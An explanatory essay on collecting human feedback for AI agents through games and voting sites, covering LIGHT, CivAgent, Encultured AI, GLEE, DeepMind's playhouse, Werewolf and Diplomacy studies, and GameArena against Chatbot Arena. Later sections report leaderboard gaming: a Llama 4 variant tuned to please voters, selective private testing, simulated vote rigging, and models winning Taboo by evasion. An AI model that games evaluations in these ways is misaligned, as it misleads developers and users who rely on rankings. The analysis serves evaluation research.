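| Language model with reinforcement learning | 9 of 15 | 25.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 5 of 15 | 1.1% |
| Hand-written rules | 1 of 15 | 13.3% |

Five people found the agent that almost never won the most human, while only one person found the rule-based agent the most human, though it won far more often. Scores would have been a poor guide to human-likeness, so the researchers had to ask the players. One participant said the agents felt more human when they seemed to adapt to how the participant behaved.

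The form of the question mattered too. The agent with the language model clearly won the comparison, but no agent's average rating for human-likeness was above the neutral point of the scale. CivAgent's bot asks players for scores, which could show that every version is unconvincing. Asking for comparisons too would help the developers find out which version is best.

### Encultured AI and the game as a safety test

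Encultured AI, a start-up that Andrew Critch and Nick Hay announced in August 2022, wanted players for a planned platform where researchers could test whether AI systems were safe and helpful around people. It promised that users would know about the experiments.

Encultured AI's founders first thought of paying people to take part. They wanted the work to be reasonably pleasant, both for the participants' sake and to keep wages down, so they asked whether they could offer a service that people would value for itself. They compared six kinds of service. Agriculture seemed unlikely to attract many users. Social media could not easily represent physical bodies, which the planned experiments needed. In education, the parents and governments who pay are mostly not the people who use the product. Healthcare came close to first place, but privacy rules made its data hard to obtain. The founders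 chose a video game because it could attract many people and simulate physical assistance.

Some of the planned experiments concerned familiar problems, such as teaching an AI system what people want. Others would test whether an AI system could care for a creature with a soft body and many imperfections, whether it would respect boundaries such as a person's skin and home or the subjects a group prefers not to discuss, and whether it could learn a culture as a newcomer does, without changing it for the worse. The founders thought safety researchers had neglected these questions. To run these tests, the company began with a physics engine, the software that determines how objects in a virtual world move and collide.

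In its announcement, Encultured AI proposed using the game as a simple test. If an experimental AI ruins everyone's fun, whether by wrecking things or by subtly spoiling the game's culture, its developers probably should not let it act on its own in the real world. Encultured AI hoped eventually to challenge leading AI companies to produce systems that could play in a way people would endorse.

A bad result on this test would be more informative than a good one. A system that makes players miserable has shown a fault, but a system may please players only because it detected that it was in a game, or because the game lacks the opportunities for harm that the system would have elsewhere.

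The founders believed that commercial incentives would support their aims, because people pay only for games they find fun. A reader of the plan objected that game companies have an incentive to make their games as addictive as they can without driving people away. The objection is serious because people who can't stop playing also pay. It also affects the proposed safety test, since an AI system that made the game harder to leave would appear to pass if the company measured fun by time spent playing.

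Another reader asked why Encultured AI would build a whole game, which might fail for ordinary commercial reasons, when it could put an AI into an existing one. The reader suggested Minecraft or Terraria, two popular building games that users can modify. A new game would have given the company control over the physics and the rules, but it would have had no players on the first day. CivAgent's developers faced the same choice and compromised by changing the rules of a popular game for their research.

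The founders later moved to healthcare. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch (2024) describes video game environments as one stage in a longer search for ways to reduce the risks from AI. Critch feared that machines might gradually take over an economy that no longer served people, and wanted to strengthen the industries that do serve them. Entertainment was one of these, but Critch saw advantages in healthcare. It would improve people's lives directly and require AI systems to help patients while respecting their autonomy and informed consent. Critch also thought that the United States and China would find each other's progress in healthcare less alarming than progress in entertainment, which could serve as propaganda. These reasons for choosing healthcare don't show whether the game could have worked.

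The new business, HealthcareAgents, has less use for its customers as a source of data. Critch explained to a reader that it gathers a patient's medical records, researches a question about their health, and helps them prepare for a doctor's appointment. It does not train AI on sensitive patient data, and patients can have their data deleted.

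## The case for recruited and paid players

LIGHT and CivAgent had to attract players who had no obligation to play. In many academic studies, researchers instead choose the players, explain the task and pay them for their time. This lets the researchers decide who plays with which agent, obtain consent before the game starts and ask detailed questions afterwards.

Recruiting players lets researchers control who plays and which agents they play with. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DeepMind researchers recruited 114 people to play a cooking game through Prolific, an online platform that supplies research participants. They admitted only United States residents with at least 20 approved studies and an approval rate of 95% or more. Each participant read a tutorial, practised alone, and then played with agents from every training method in the comparison, so a weak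 player lowered the scores of all the methods, not just one. LIGHT assigned its models at random, but its players averaged about three episodes, so few of them can have played with every model.

Even so, researchers who hire players may not know exactly who played. For *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), 4,776 people from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk played a game in groups of four. The researchers recorded no identifying details. They used exclusion lists to keep people from joining again, but because they collected data on two platforms over about eight months, they could not be certain that every participant was a different person.

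### Bonuses and what they encourage

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of paid players with language models. It uses three kinds of two-player game. In bargaining, the players divide a sum of money that may lose value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. In persuasion, a seller who knows whether each product is good tries to convince a buyer who doesn't. Thirteen language models played one another, and 3,405 people recruited through Mechanical Turk played against one of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The human games covered 195 combinations of rules and roles.

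Participants earned a base rate of $6 an hour plus a performance bonus that averaged another $6 an hour. To see why the bonus depended on performance, suppose Ana is dividing $1,000 of pretend money with the model, and each round of delay costs her 10%. The model offers her $100. If she earns the same whatever happens, her best move is to accept and go on to another task. If her bonus grows with her share, she has a reason to refuse and propose an even split. If the model agrees, she gets $500, worth $450 after the delay. Researchers can learn something about how she bargains from her refusal, whereas a quick acceptance might mean only that she wanted to finish.

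The researchers also tied the bonus to the sum at stake, so that a million dollars would feel different from a hundred. The bonus averaged $3 an hour when players were bargaining over hundreds of pretend dollars, $6 for tens of thousands and $9 for a million, so it only tripled as the pretend stakes grew ten-thousandfold. One instruction screen for a $10,000 game listed an average bonus of 15 cents. The experiment therefore can't show how people would bargain over large sums of real money.

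Two checks removed inattentive players. The rules contained a hidden request to type a code word, and anyone who missed it could not play. After the game, players answered a question about its details. If they got it wrong, the researchers gave them no completion code and deleted their games. AI programs posing as participants could probably pass both checks. The researchers also barred anyone from playing the same kind of game more than once in 12 hours.

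In both roles, people gained more than any of the thirteen models in persuasion and less than any of them in negotiation. In bargaining, people did better than every model when they made the first offer and worse than every model when they received it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people let the opening offer influence them too much. The correlation between first offer and final payoff was 0.63 when the model opened against a person, but only 0.18 when a person opened against the model. Rewarding an agent for its own winnings might therefore train it to open by demanding nearly everything.

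Shapira and colleagues could find this pattern because they chose who played each role and kept the rules the same. But the human players met only one opponent, and in the researchers' own data, a model's results depend heavily on its opponent. The 3,405 players also average only about 17 for each of the 195 combinations, although the researchers concentrated on a few main ones. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

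Other studies needed different bonuses because they asked different questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compared how people and agents coped when a familiar game changed. Paying people for a small drop in score would have encouraged them to play badly before the change, so the researchers offered up to £3 for good scores both before and after it. In the four-player game, the researchers gave each point a lower cash value when a group started with more coins, so a lucky start alone did not raise anyone's pay. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game and gave extra rewards for the highest scores. These rewards suited its aim of comparing agents with the best one, three or five players, but they give a player who has fallen behind little reason to keep trying.

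Any bonus for success also affects what players care about. The participants in the cooking game earned 10 cents for each dish they served, so they had a reason to put up with an unpleasant partner who cooked quickly. Such payments help researchers measure skill but are a poor way to find out whether an agent is pleasant to play with.

### Contractors who taught an agent

When people judge an agent, there is often no score on which to base a bonus. DeepMind paid the contractors in its virtual playhouse a fixed hourly rate. In the first large collection, for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), people worked in pairs. One received a prompt, such as to ask for an object, and made up an instruction to fit it, which the other carried out. With 24 basic prompts and up to ten extra conditions, such as referring to things by colour, the researchers could make sure that rare skills appeared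 often enough in the data, whereas ordinary players would have done whatever they enjoyed.

The contractors could still be as imprecise as people usually are. One asked for "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red aeroplane, but the partner lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table. The researchers collected 610,608 episodes containing 320,144 different instructions.

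The episodes averaged 55 seconds and totaled about 9,300 hours of play. Each involved two people, so that is nearly 19,000 hours of paid time. At the $12 an hour that GLEE's players averaged, the wages would have been about $224,000. That would have covered only the data for the imitation stage, before anyone judged an agent.

Two years later, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave people more specialised jobs. In some sessions a second person watched the agent, took over its avatar when it failed, finished the task and handed control back. These corrections showed the agent what to do in the situations it handled worst. Other people watched recordings and made 5.1 million marks of progress or error on 364,690 episodes, about 14 for every five minutes. Most episodes had only one judge, so their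 marks reflect one person's opinion.

The researchers used marks because free conversations in two different rooms are hard to compare. They treated each mark as a choice between two moments in the same episode. Suppose the agent is told to put an orange duck on a shelf, and a judge marks the moment it picks up the duck as progress. The reward model scores everything up to a given moment, and it learns from this mark to score the later moment higher, using the same formula as for preference votes. During training, the agent's reward at each step is the change in this score, so the reward is positive when it picks up the duck and negative when it drops the duck on the floor. The method would also work for Ana's conversation with the ferryman, which happened only once, because a judge could compare its later moments with its earlier ones.

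After this training, the agents succeeded in 89% of live interactions. In a separate test on 162 recorded scenarios, they beat an agent with more than twice as many parameters that had learned only by imitation. The researchers trained a third group of agents with rewards from six hand-written tests. Those agents did well on the tests but badly on instructions that people had made up, which is the strongest argument for paying judges.

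But paid judging has to continue as the agent improves, because the reward model is reliable only for behaviour close to what the judges have seen. Abramson and colleagues collected 55,000 episodes and then another 66,000 for two rounds of training on building towers. If each episode lasted the full five minutes, that is about 10,000 hours of play for a single skill. LIGHT's supporters can fairly reply that players of a popular game would keep supplying new data as long as they enjoyed it.

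The expense also led DeepMind to move away from live play. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) says that sessions with people are slow because they happen in real time, and that scores vary because each person sets different tasks and may score differently from one session to the next. The researchers therefore began to take situations from old sessions, let each agent continue from there, and have people judge the recordings. In the 162-scenario test, each agent attempted every scenario ten times. Every agent faced the same tasks, but the judges could no longer respond to what the agent did.

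### When experts are worth the money

Hiring also lets researchers find people with rare knowledge. For *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with 17 experienced players of Werewolf. In this game, a few players are secretly werewolves who kill a villager each night, and everyone debates and votes by day on whom to eliminate. The researchers asked the experts to write down their reasons for each action, speech and vote. Recordings of online games would have supplied plenty of speeches but not these reasons.

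The training data covered 331 games with 3,759 speeches and 3,875 votes. The games took more than 1,000 hours, or about three hours each. The researchers say only that they paid the experts "much more than the average local salary".

A language model first learned to imitate the experts, writing out its reasoning before it spoke or acted. It then played against a varied group of other models and learned from moves marked as good or bad based on game rules, votes and a checking model. In 51 games set aside for testing, the original model correctly identified a player's side 63.9% of the time. After the imitation stage, it did so 79.3% of the time, slightly above the human players' 76.1%.

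Imitation also made the agent sound human. In games that mixed people and AI systems, human players correctly identified OpenAI's GPT-4o as an AI 76.6% of the time. They correctly identified the agent 53.0% of the time after imitation alone, which is close to guessing, and the second stage lowered this only slightly, to 48.9%.

The second stage did more for winning, raising the agent's average win rate against other models from 54.6% to 61.0%. A smaller version that learned good and bad moves only from the experts' records did about 13 points worse than one that played games. The final agent beat teams of experienced people in 12 of 20 games, too few games to show that it was the better player.

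A cheaper experiment with experts was less encouraging. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and often lie. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 guessed which messages in 102 conversations were lies. Three tournament players criticised the guesses in writing, and GPT-4 revised the guesses using their criticism. Each expert worked for about four hours and received $100, including a $20 bonus for finishing. GPT-4 also criticised the same guesses, at a total cost of $7.59. Neither the experts nor GPT-4 knew which messages were lies.

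GPT-4's criticism helped more, giving a lie-detection score 29% higher than the best expert's comments did. The score rises when more lies are caught and fewer honest messages are suspected. But every method scored poorly. The people who had received the messages during the original game scored 0.247 out of 1, and the best GPT-4 version scored about 0.30. GPT-4's comments were also five to eight times as long as the experts', and GPT-4 itself did the revising, so its own kind of advice may have been easier for it to follow.

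The two studies suggest that expert pay is better spent on what experts know first-hand than on their guesses about other people. The Werewolf players recorded their own reasons, which nobody else could have supplied. The Diplomacy players had to guess whether strangers were being honest, and people are bad at that even when they are good at the game.

### Testing games that AI systems built

In more recent work, recruited players have judged entire games written by language models, so the agent being tested is the game's programmer rather than a character in it. For *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a model produced simple versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. The researchers recruited 106 people through Prolific, who each played ten randomly chosen games for two minutes apiece. This gave about ten or eleven results per game from only 35 hours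 of play.

The study's main purpose was to compare people with AI systems. The best of seven models from 2025 reached 8.5% of the typical human score, although each model took far longer than the people did. Ying and colleagues also asked the participants how much fun the games were, and the average rating was 52.4 out of 100. The games were simpler remakes of originals that had all earned more than 4.5 stars out of 5 from at least 10,000 reviewers. The simplification may explain part of the gap, but so may the fact that the reviewers had chosen their games while the participants played whatever they were given. The study can't separate the two explanations.

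The paper's coauthors had already improved the games without the participants' help. They played each draft and told a model what to fix, over an average of 4.7 rounds. *AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) included players' opinions in the revision cycle and compared them with other kinds of feedback.

The researchers began with more than 1,000 volunteers. They interviewed those with relevant gaming experience, watched them test a game, and kept people who could support their ratings with specific observations. The 63 who remained produced 11,794 usable ratings, about 187 each. The paper gives no rate of pay, so it is better evidence for careful recruitment than for payment. Before each test, a player read about a commercial game and watched a video of it. The player then tried the AI system's imitation and rated, from 0 to 100, how much of the original's quality it had reached. Players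 did not know which model had made a game or what feedback it had received.

For the feedback experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a game for each of 15 tasks twice, once using Codex and once using OpenCode, two programs that let a model write and run code. Each of the 30 games then went through three rounds of revision under four separate conditions. In the first, the model received the same general instructions for every game. In the second, it received a report from an automatic checker, which tested whether the game loaded, responded to keys, kept score and so on. In the third, it received short criticisms from at least three experienced developers. In the fourth, it received the players' average ratings and a summary of their comments. The table shows how the scores had changed by the end.

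| Feedback | Players' rating, Codex | Players' rating, OpenCode | Automatic score, Codex | Automatic score, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | +0.13 | −0.62 | +1.79 | +2.81 |
| Automatic report | −3.72 | −2.97 | +3.49 | +4.45 |
| Developers' criticisms | +3.88 | +2.55 | +1.51 | +3.51 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +5.19 | +4.93 | +3.55 | +2.30 |

The study's main result is that with Codex, games revised after player feedback ended 8.92 points ahead of games revised after automatic reports. About 5.2 points of that lead came from improvement in the games revised after player feedback. The other 3.7 or so came from the automatic reports, which made the games worse in players' judgment while raising their automatic scores. A better measure of what the players contributed is the lead over games revised with general instructions, which was 5.07 points with Codex and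 5.55 with OpenCode.

Another problem with the 8.92 points is that 159 of the 420 final ratings of games revised after player feedback came from people who had earlier given feedback on the same game. Those people may have recognised their own suggestions or become better at playing. When Zhou and colleagues left out their ratings, player feedback's lead over automatic reports fell to 3.67 points with Codex and 5.01 with OpenCode.

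Players would notice some of the improvements at once. In one racing game, the left and right steering keys were reversed until players complained. But half the tests lasted 73 seconds or less, so they could not show whether a game became dull after an hour. Even the best condition ended at 46.8 out of 100, which on the study's scale is clearly below similar commercial games.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to train a model that scores games from recordings of people playing them. On games it had not seen, its average error was 7.45 points, compared with 24.82 for GPT-6 Astra without this training. But the two matched people's ranking of the games almost equally well, with correlations of 0.383 and 0.381. The training seems to have taught the model more about how strictly people score games than about which games they prefer.

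### The price of an hour and the people who leave

Only some studies report enough detail to compare costs. The table shows payments to participants and excludes platform fees and researchers' time.

| Study | Pay per hour | Pay per contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, bargaining and similar games | $12 on average | 66 cents per player |
| Banerjee and colleagues, Diplomacy experts | $25 | 98 cents per conversation criticised |
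| *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* | £8.50, or about £12 with the full bonus | £7 to £10 per participant |
| *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* | at most £16 to £24 | up to £8 per participant |

The cost of a contribution depends more on its length than on the hourly rate. GLEE recruited 3,405 players for $2,245, or about 66 cents each, which buys little more than three minutes at $12 an hour. The Diplomacy experts earned about twice as much per hour but needed less than two and a half minutes for each conversation. GPT-4 did the same job for about 7 cents a conversation. At GLEE's rate, the 321 hours of play behind AAAWorld's ratings would have cost about $3,900, or 33 cents a rating, excluding the interviews and the time spent on the original games' videos. LIGHT reports only ratios, so its figures don't show whether its unpaid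 players cost less per hour.

Paying people to play short tasks is cheap enough to allow large samples, but studies of long games usually have small ones. *Game2Player* (2026), which tests agents on video games, recruited 15 people through advertisements and let them play for up to ten minutes per attempt. They succeeded in 51.8% of their attempts. Different people played different tasks, so a low human score on one task may mean that the task was hard or that the person who tried it was not very good.

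A less obvious problem is what to do with the sessions of people who leave early. Participants in *Game2Player* could stop whenever they liked, as research ethics requires. Many researchers discard unfinished sessions. The 2025 study of changed games excluded people who did not complete every phase, had clearly stopped playing, or reported technical trouble, and analysed the remaining 128. Those exclusions are reasonable for measuring how well people play when they are trying, but they would be a mistake in a study of whether an agent is enjoyable.

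Suppose 100 people play with an agent, and 30 find it so tedious that they quit. The 70 who finish rate it 4 out of 5 on average, and the quitters would have given it 2. The published average is 4, but the average across all 100 players would have been 3.4. A better agent that kept its critics playing until the end could get a lower published rating.

Payment can also hide the same boredom. The 2025 study paid participants £7 for completing the whole session, which gave bored participants a reason to stay. In LIGHT, paid crowdworkers gave the larger and smaller models almost identical overall scores, while unpaid players left the larger one more often. Researchers who want control but also want players to feel free to leave could pay people for the time they spend, tell them there is no further penalty for leaving, and report how many left each agent and when.

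## Whether a game yields more usable feedback than a chat window

A developer can find out which model people prefer without a game. Voting websites let visitors compare two answers to their own question and pick the better one, and the largest such site has collected more than 80 million votes. Supporters of games argue that most visitors never vote, and that a vote reveals little about what a model can do. *GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument by comparing three games with Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site.

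### How a voting site ranks models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. Like the French site compar:IA, it shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and reveals the names only after they vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena picks the models and the visitor presses one of four buttons: the first answer is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad. Visitors can also compare two models they choose or chat with just one, but these conversations do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

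The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that also turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. Ranking by share of votes won would favour any model that happened to face weak opponents. Here each model gets a single score s for everything it writes, and the odds that A wins a vote against B are e^(s(A) − s(B)) to 1.

Suppose A has beaten C in 70 of 100 votes, B has beaten C in 75 of 100, and no votes have compared A with B. Let C's score be zero. A's score is then the natural logarithm of 70/30, which is 0.85, and B's is the logarithm of 75/25, which is 1.10. With these scores, the formula gives B a 56% chance of beating A, so B ranks higher. When many models have been compared with one another, no set of scores fits every pair exactly, so the software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The site then converts these scores to the chess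 rating scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, but it also makes each model's position depend on votes about other models. If another 20 people voted for C over B, B's score would fall to 0.51 and A would overtake it, although none of those people had voted on A.

Chatbot Arena became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had recorded more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June. Visitors get free answers from the models in return for voting. The company's income comes from a paid evaluation service, which was bringing in $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors put in another $200 million and valued the company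 at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

### Three games with a right answer

Hu and colleagues wanted to measure how well models reason, and thought votes did not separate this from how much people liked an answer. They adapted three existing games in which the model has to work something out.

In Akinator, the player thinks of an object and the model asks up to 20 questions, which the player answers with yes, no, probably yes, probably no or don't know. The model wins if it guesses the object.

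In Taboo, the player receives a secret word and has five messages, of up to 140 characters each, to make the model say it. The player can't use the word, and the model wins if it guesses the word. One player asked about islands near Australia and New Zealand, then asked which ethnic group had the highest rate of obesity. Llama 3.1 mentioned Samoa in its answer, identified it as the secret word, and won.

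In Bluffing, the player makes a statement, such as "I have been to space". The model asks up to five questions and then decides whether the statement is true.

Over ten weeks in the summer of 2024, the researchers collected 2,240 sessions with five models, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones. They wrote five sets of instructions for each game and picked one at random for each session, so the results would not depend on one choice of wording. The table shows how often each model won and two further measures from Akinator.

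| Model | Akinator wins | Taboo wins | Bluffing wins | Akinator lists that included the object | Average turn when the object first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 61% | 67% | 27.8% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 67% | 58% | 20.3% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 61% | 60% | 19.8% | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 62% | 44% | 15.9% | 14.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2% | 66% | 0% | 6.5% | 18.1 |

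The last two columns come from a method that Hu and colleagues call retrospective analysis. After a game ended, they went back to each of the player's answers in the transcript. They gave the model the conversation up to that point, with the original instructions and settings, and asked it to list the most likely objects in order. They could then check each list against the object the player had in mind.

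In one session the object was an electric guitar. After the player's first answer, that the object would fit in a hand, Gemini listed balls, coins and keys. After the fourth answer, an electric guitar was fourth on its list, and Gemini guessed it on turn 15. Nine of the 15 lists included it, a recall rate of 60%. Hu and colleagues use the recall rate to measure how well a model combines several pieces of information. They use the turn when the object first appears, and its place on the last list, to measure deduction.

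The researchers also measured the quality of the model's questions. A good question in Akinator divides the remaining objects in half, so they took the difference between the number of listed objects that would get a yes and the number that would get a no, then divided it by the length of the list. An even split scores 0, and a question that would get a yes for seven objects out of ten scores 0.4. The five models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62, so a typical question split the list roughly four to one.

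For Taboo, the researchers asked the models for lists of likely words. For Bluffing, they asked for a verdict after each answer, on a five-step scale from true to false, and measured how often the verdict was right, whether it moved towards the truth, and how much it shifted between answers. When one player claimed to teach at a middle school, Claude's verdicts were "possibly false" twice, "possibly true" twice and finally "true". The verdict moved three steps over four transitions, giving a "hopping penalty" of 0.75. A low penalty can mean steady progress, but it can also mean that a model never reaches a verdict. Mistral Large had one of the lowest penalties, 0.27, but won no games because it often failed to give a verdict.

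In the guitar session, the model seems to have made up a new list each time. An electric guitar was at the top of the seventh list, missing from the eighth, and back at the top of the ninth, although the only answer between the seventh and eighth was that the object was not a gaming console. This is a reason to doubt that the lists record what the model was thinking during the game, which is how Hu and colleagues treat them. The lists are still useful as a series of small tests of what a model can infer from the answers so far, each with a known solution, and one vote on Chatbot Arena provides nothing comparable.

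### Why 86.9% and 4% are hard to compare

Hu and colleagues compared their game sessions from one week in late August 2024 with Chatbot Arena's conversations from the same week. They counted a session as useful if the player finished the game and reported the result, and a conversation as useful if it included at least one vote. By these criteria, 86.9% of the game sessions were useful, but only 4% of the conversations were.

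Pay could explain most of this gap. Hu and colleagues recruited their players through CloudResearch, a labour platform, and paid them $8 an hour. Chatbot Arena's visitors earned nothing and could close the page as soon as they had read their answers. The researchers never offered the games to unpaid players, so their figure does not show how many people would have finished without pay.

Their definition of useful data also requires a session to be complete but sets no standard for its quality. In one session of Taboo, the player's only clues were that something "originates from the field" and that people grow its main ingredient there. Mistral Large kept asking for more information and then told the player to start asking questions. The player replied, "What questions am I asking", and the model won. That session meets the definition, but its result is not evidence of how the model reasons.

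Another weakness of Bluffing is that the researchers relied on players to say afterwards whether they had lied. They could safely ignore a player who claimed to have green skin, but they could not check whether another really owned two cats and a turtle.

The 4% figure shouldn't be taken as a fixed limit on how many visitors will vote. Hu and colleagues do not specify whether the total included conversations with a single model, where visitors had nothing to compare. Arena's figures for June 2026 give about 12 votes for every 100 conversations across the whole site, though one conversation can contain several votes.

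A low voting rate matters less when a site has many visitors. By January 2025, researchers could study about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, while ten weeks of GameArena had produced 2,240 sessions. At a 4% voting rate, though, someone has to pay for the models' answers in about 25 conversations to get one with a vote. A game session also costs money, for wages and for up to 20 turns of conversation. LIGHT's researchers compared the cost of players' and crowdworkers' lines, but Hu and colleagues give no cost per useful session, so it is unclear whether the game or the chat window is cheaper.

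Their survey of enjoyment is a fairer comparison, because the same 100 recruited people tried both sites. Each played at least three rounds of a randomly chosen game and voted on answers in Chatbot Arena. More than 70% liked the games, and 45% enjoyed voting. More than 80% found the games satisfying, compared with fewer than 40% for voting. Over half said they would like to play frequently.

Pay can't explain these differences, but the voting task was somewhat artificial. Chatbot Arena's regular visitors often come with a question they want answered, while the participants had to think of a question or borrow one from a list of samples. People who don't need an answer have little reason to enjoy comparing two. Three rounds are also too few to show whether the games would stay enjoyable. The survey is good evidence that recruited people would rather play than vote, but weak evidence that a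 game would attract more volunteers than a free chatbot.

### What a ranking of five models can prove

Useful feedback should also rank models sensibly, but a game's rules can distort the ranking, as they do in Taboo. Mistral Large won 2% of its Akinator games and none of its Bluffing games, but 66% of its Taboo games, second only to GPT-4o. A Taboo player has only five messages to make the model say the target word, so a model can win by saying as little as possible. In one session, a player asked GPT-4o to combine parts of two names, and it refused to guess, saying it "must be careful not to fall into any traps".

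Hu and colleagues noticed the problem and argued that the lists of likely words were a better measure than wins. To check, they compared their rankings with those of LiveBench Reasoning and GPQA, two sets of difficult questions with known answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. Five models make ten pairs, so if two rankings agree on nine pairs and disagree on one, tau is 0.8.

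The ranking by Taboo wins correlated at −0.2 with both sets of questions, while the rankings from the lists in Akinator and Taboo correlated at 0.8 with both. Chatbot Arena's ranking matched LiveBench's on seven of ten pairs, a correlation of 0.4. These results appear to favour the games but rest on very little data.

Five models can finish in 120 orders. One matches a given ranking exactly, and four differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, so a correlation of 0.8 or more would arise by chance in 5 of 120 cases, or 4.2%. Hu and colleagues used an approximation that is unsuitable for so few models, and reported a probability of 0.57%. They also treated a correlation of at least 0.6 as significant, but this would arise by chance in 14 of 120 cases, or 11.7%.

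The four correlations of 0.8 are also one result. LiveBench and GPQA rank the five models in the same order, and the two rankings from the lists match each other, so the researchers compared the same two orders four times. The only advantage of the list rankings over Chatbot Arena is that they put two more pairs of models in the same order as LiveBench does.

Taboo's agreement with LiveBench may be overstated. The published ranking from Taboo's word lists has GPT-4o second and Gemini third, but Llama and Mistral Large both found the right word earlier than either of them, and Gemini placed it higher on the final list than GPT-4o did. The published Akinator ranking is based on the turn when the right object first appeared. If the researchers had ranked the Taboo results the same way, the correlation with LiveBench would have been 0.4, no better than Chatbot Arena's.

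It is also unfair to judge a site that asks people which answer they prefer by its agreement with a reasoning test. A model that excels at logic puzzles may still write replies that nobody wants to read. GameArena's sessions can't reveal this, because players didn't have to say whether the model's questions were pleasant or well written. A developer who wanted to improve the characters in a role-playing game would learn more from votes on their lines.

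### Looks, private tests and rigged votes

Critics of voting sites say that people reward answers for looking good. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes favour answers that seem helpful and do much less to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from one such site and disagreed with 52% of them, including one for an answer that invented a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluations, so it benefits if customers distrust free votes, and its reviewers had not asked the questions themselves. Still, a visitor who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer, and may not notice when a confident reply is wrong.

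Arena responds with a statistical correction called style control. It adds features of the answers' style, such as length, to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimates how much each one affects the vote. A model's score should then depend less on presentation. The correction can account for length but not for whether a visitor checked the facts.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and changed their rules. According to Surge AI, Maverick answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving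 the time.

An advantage of a game with a right answer is that a model gets no credit for using emojis. But a company could also train a model to exploit a game's weaknesses. It could top a ranking based on Taboo wins just by teaching its model to be evasive.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had been testing many versions in private and publishing only the best result. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. Testing so many can raise the published score by luck alone. If a company enters 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

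The companies also received unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. In the researchers' experiments, raising the share of the site's data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from the site's own questions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclosed this interest.

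That last experiment is also evidence in favour of chat windows, since the data clearly helped to train a model. As with LIGHT, the test resembled the training data, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Hu and colleagues used their game sessions only to rank models, so GameArena provides no comparable evidence about training.

The site's operators disputed parts of the criticism, denying that entering several versions automatically gives a company an advantage and saying they tried to meet every developer's requests for tests, The Decoder reported. Arena added that any bias from choosing the luckiest version disappears quickly as new votes arrive, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until then. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it does not address a company that uses private tests to learn what voters like and then trains a model to supply it.

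The rules have since become clearer, but they still allow the practice. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets every developer test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking, and if it was tested before release, its score stays preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and for the publication of every score, but the current rules include neither.

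Votes can also be dishonest. Some people mislead public chatbots for fun, but anyone with a financial stake in a ranking has a stronger motive. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attack. Only about 1% of new contests would include a given model, but because every vote affects the whole ranking, a few hundred dishonest votes on other models could raise its position.

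*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that the weakness remains in any ranking that uses the Bradley-Terry formula and lets the public choose the questions, vote or enter models. In a set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, dishonest voting alone could raise a model by up to 20 places. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. When the researchers also chose favourable questions and added extra models, a model could rise by up to 45 places. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had been in more contests.

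Both teams ran simulations, which show what an attacker could do but not whether anyone has done it. The live site has far more votes than Fleisig and colleagues' dataset, which should make the rankings of established models harder to change. However, a new model can enter the ranking with only 1,000 votes. The site already removes answers in which a model gives its name, and Fleisig and colleagues suggest further protections.

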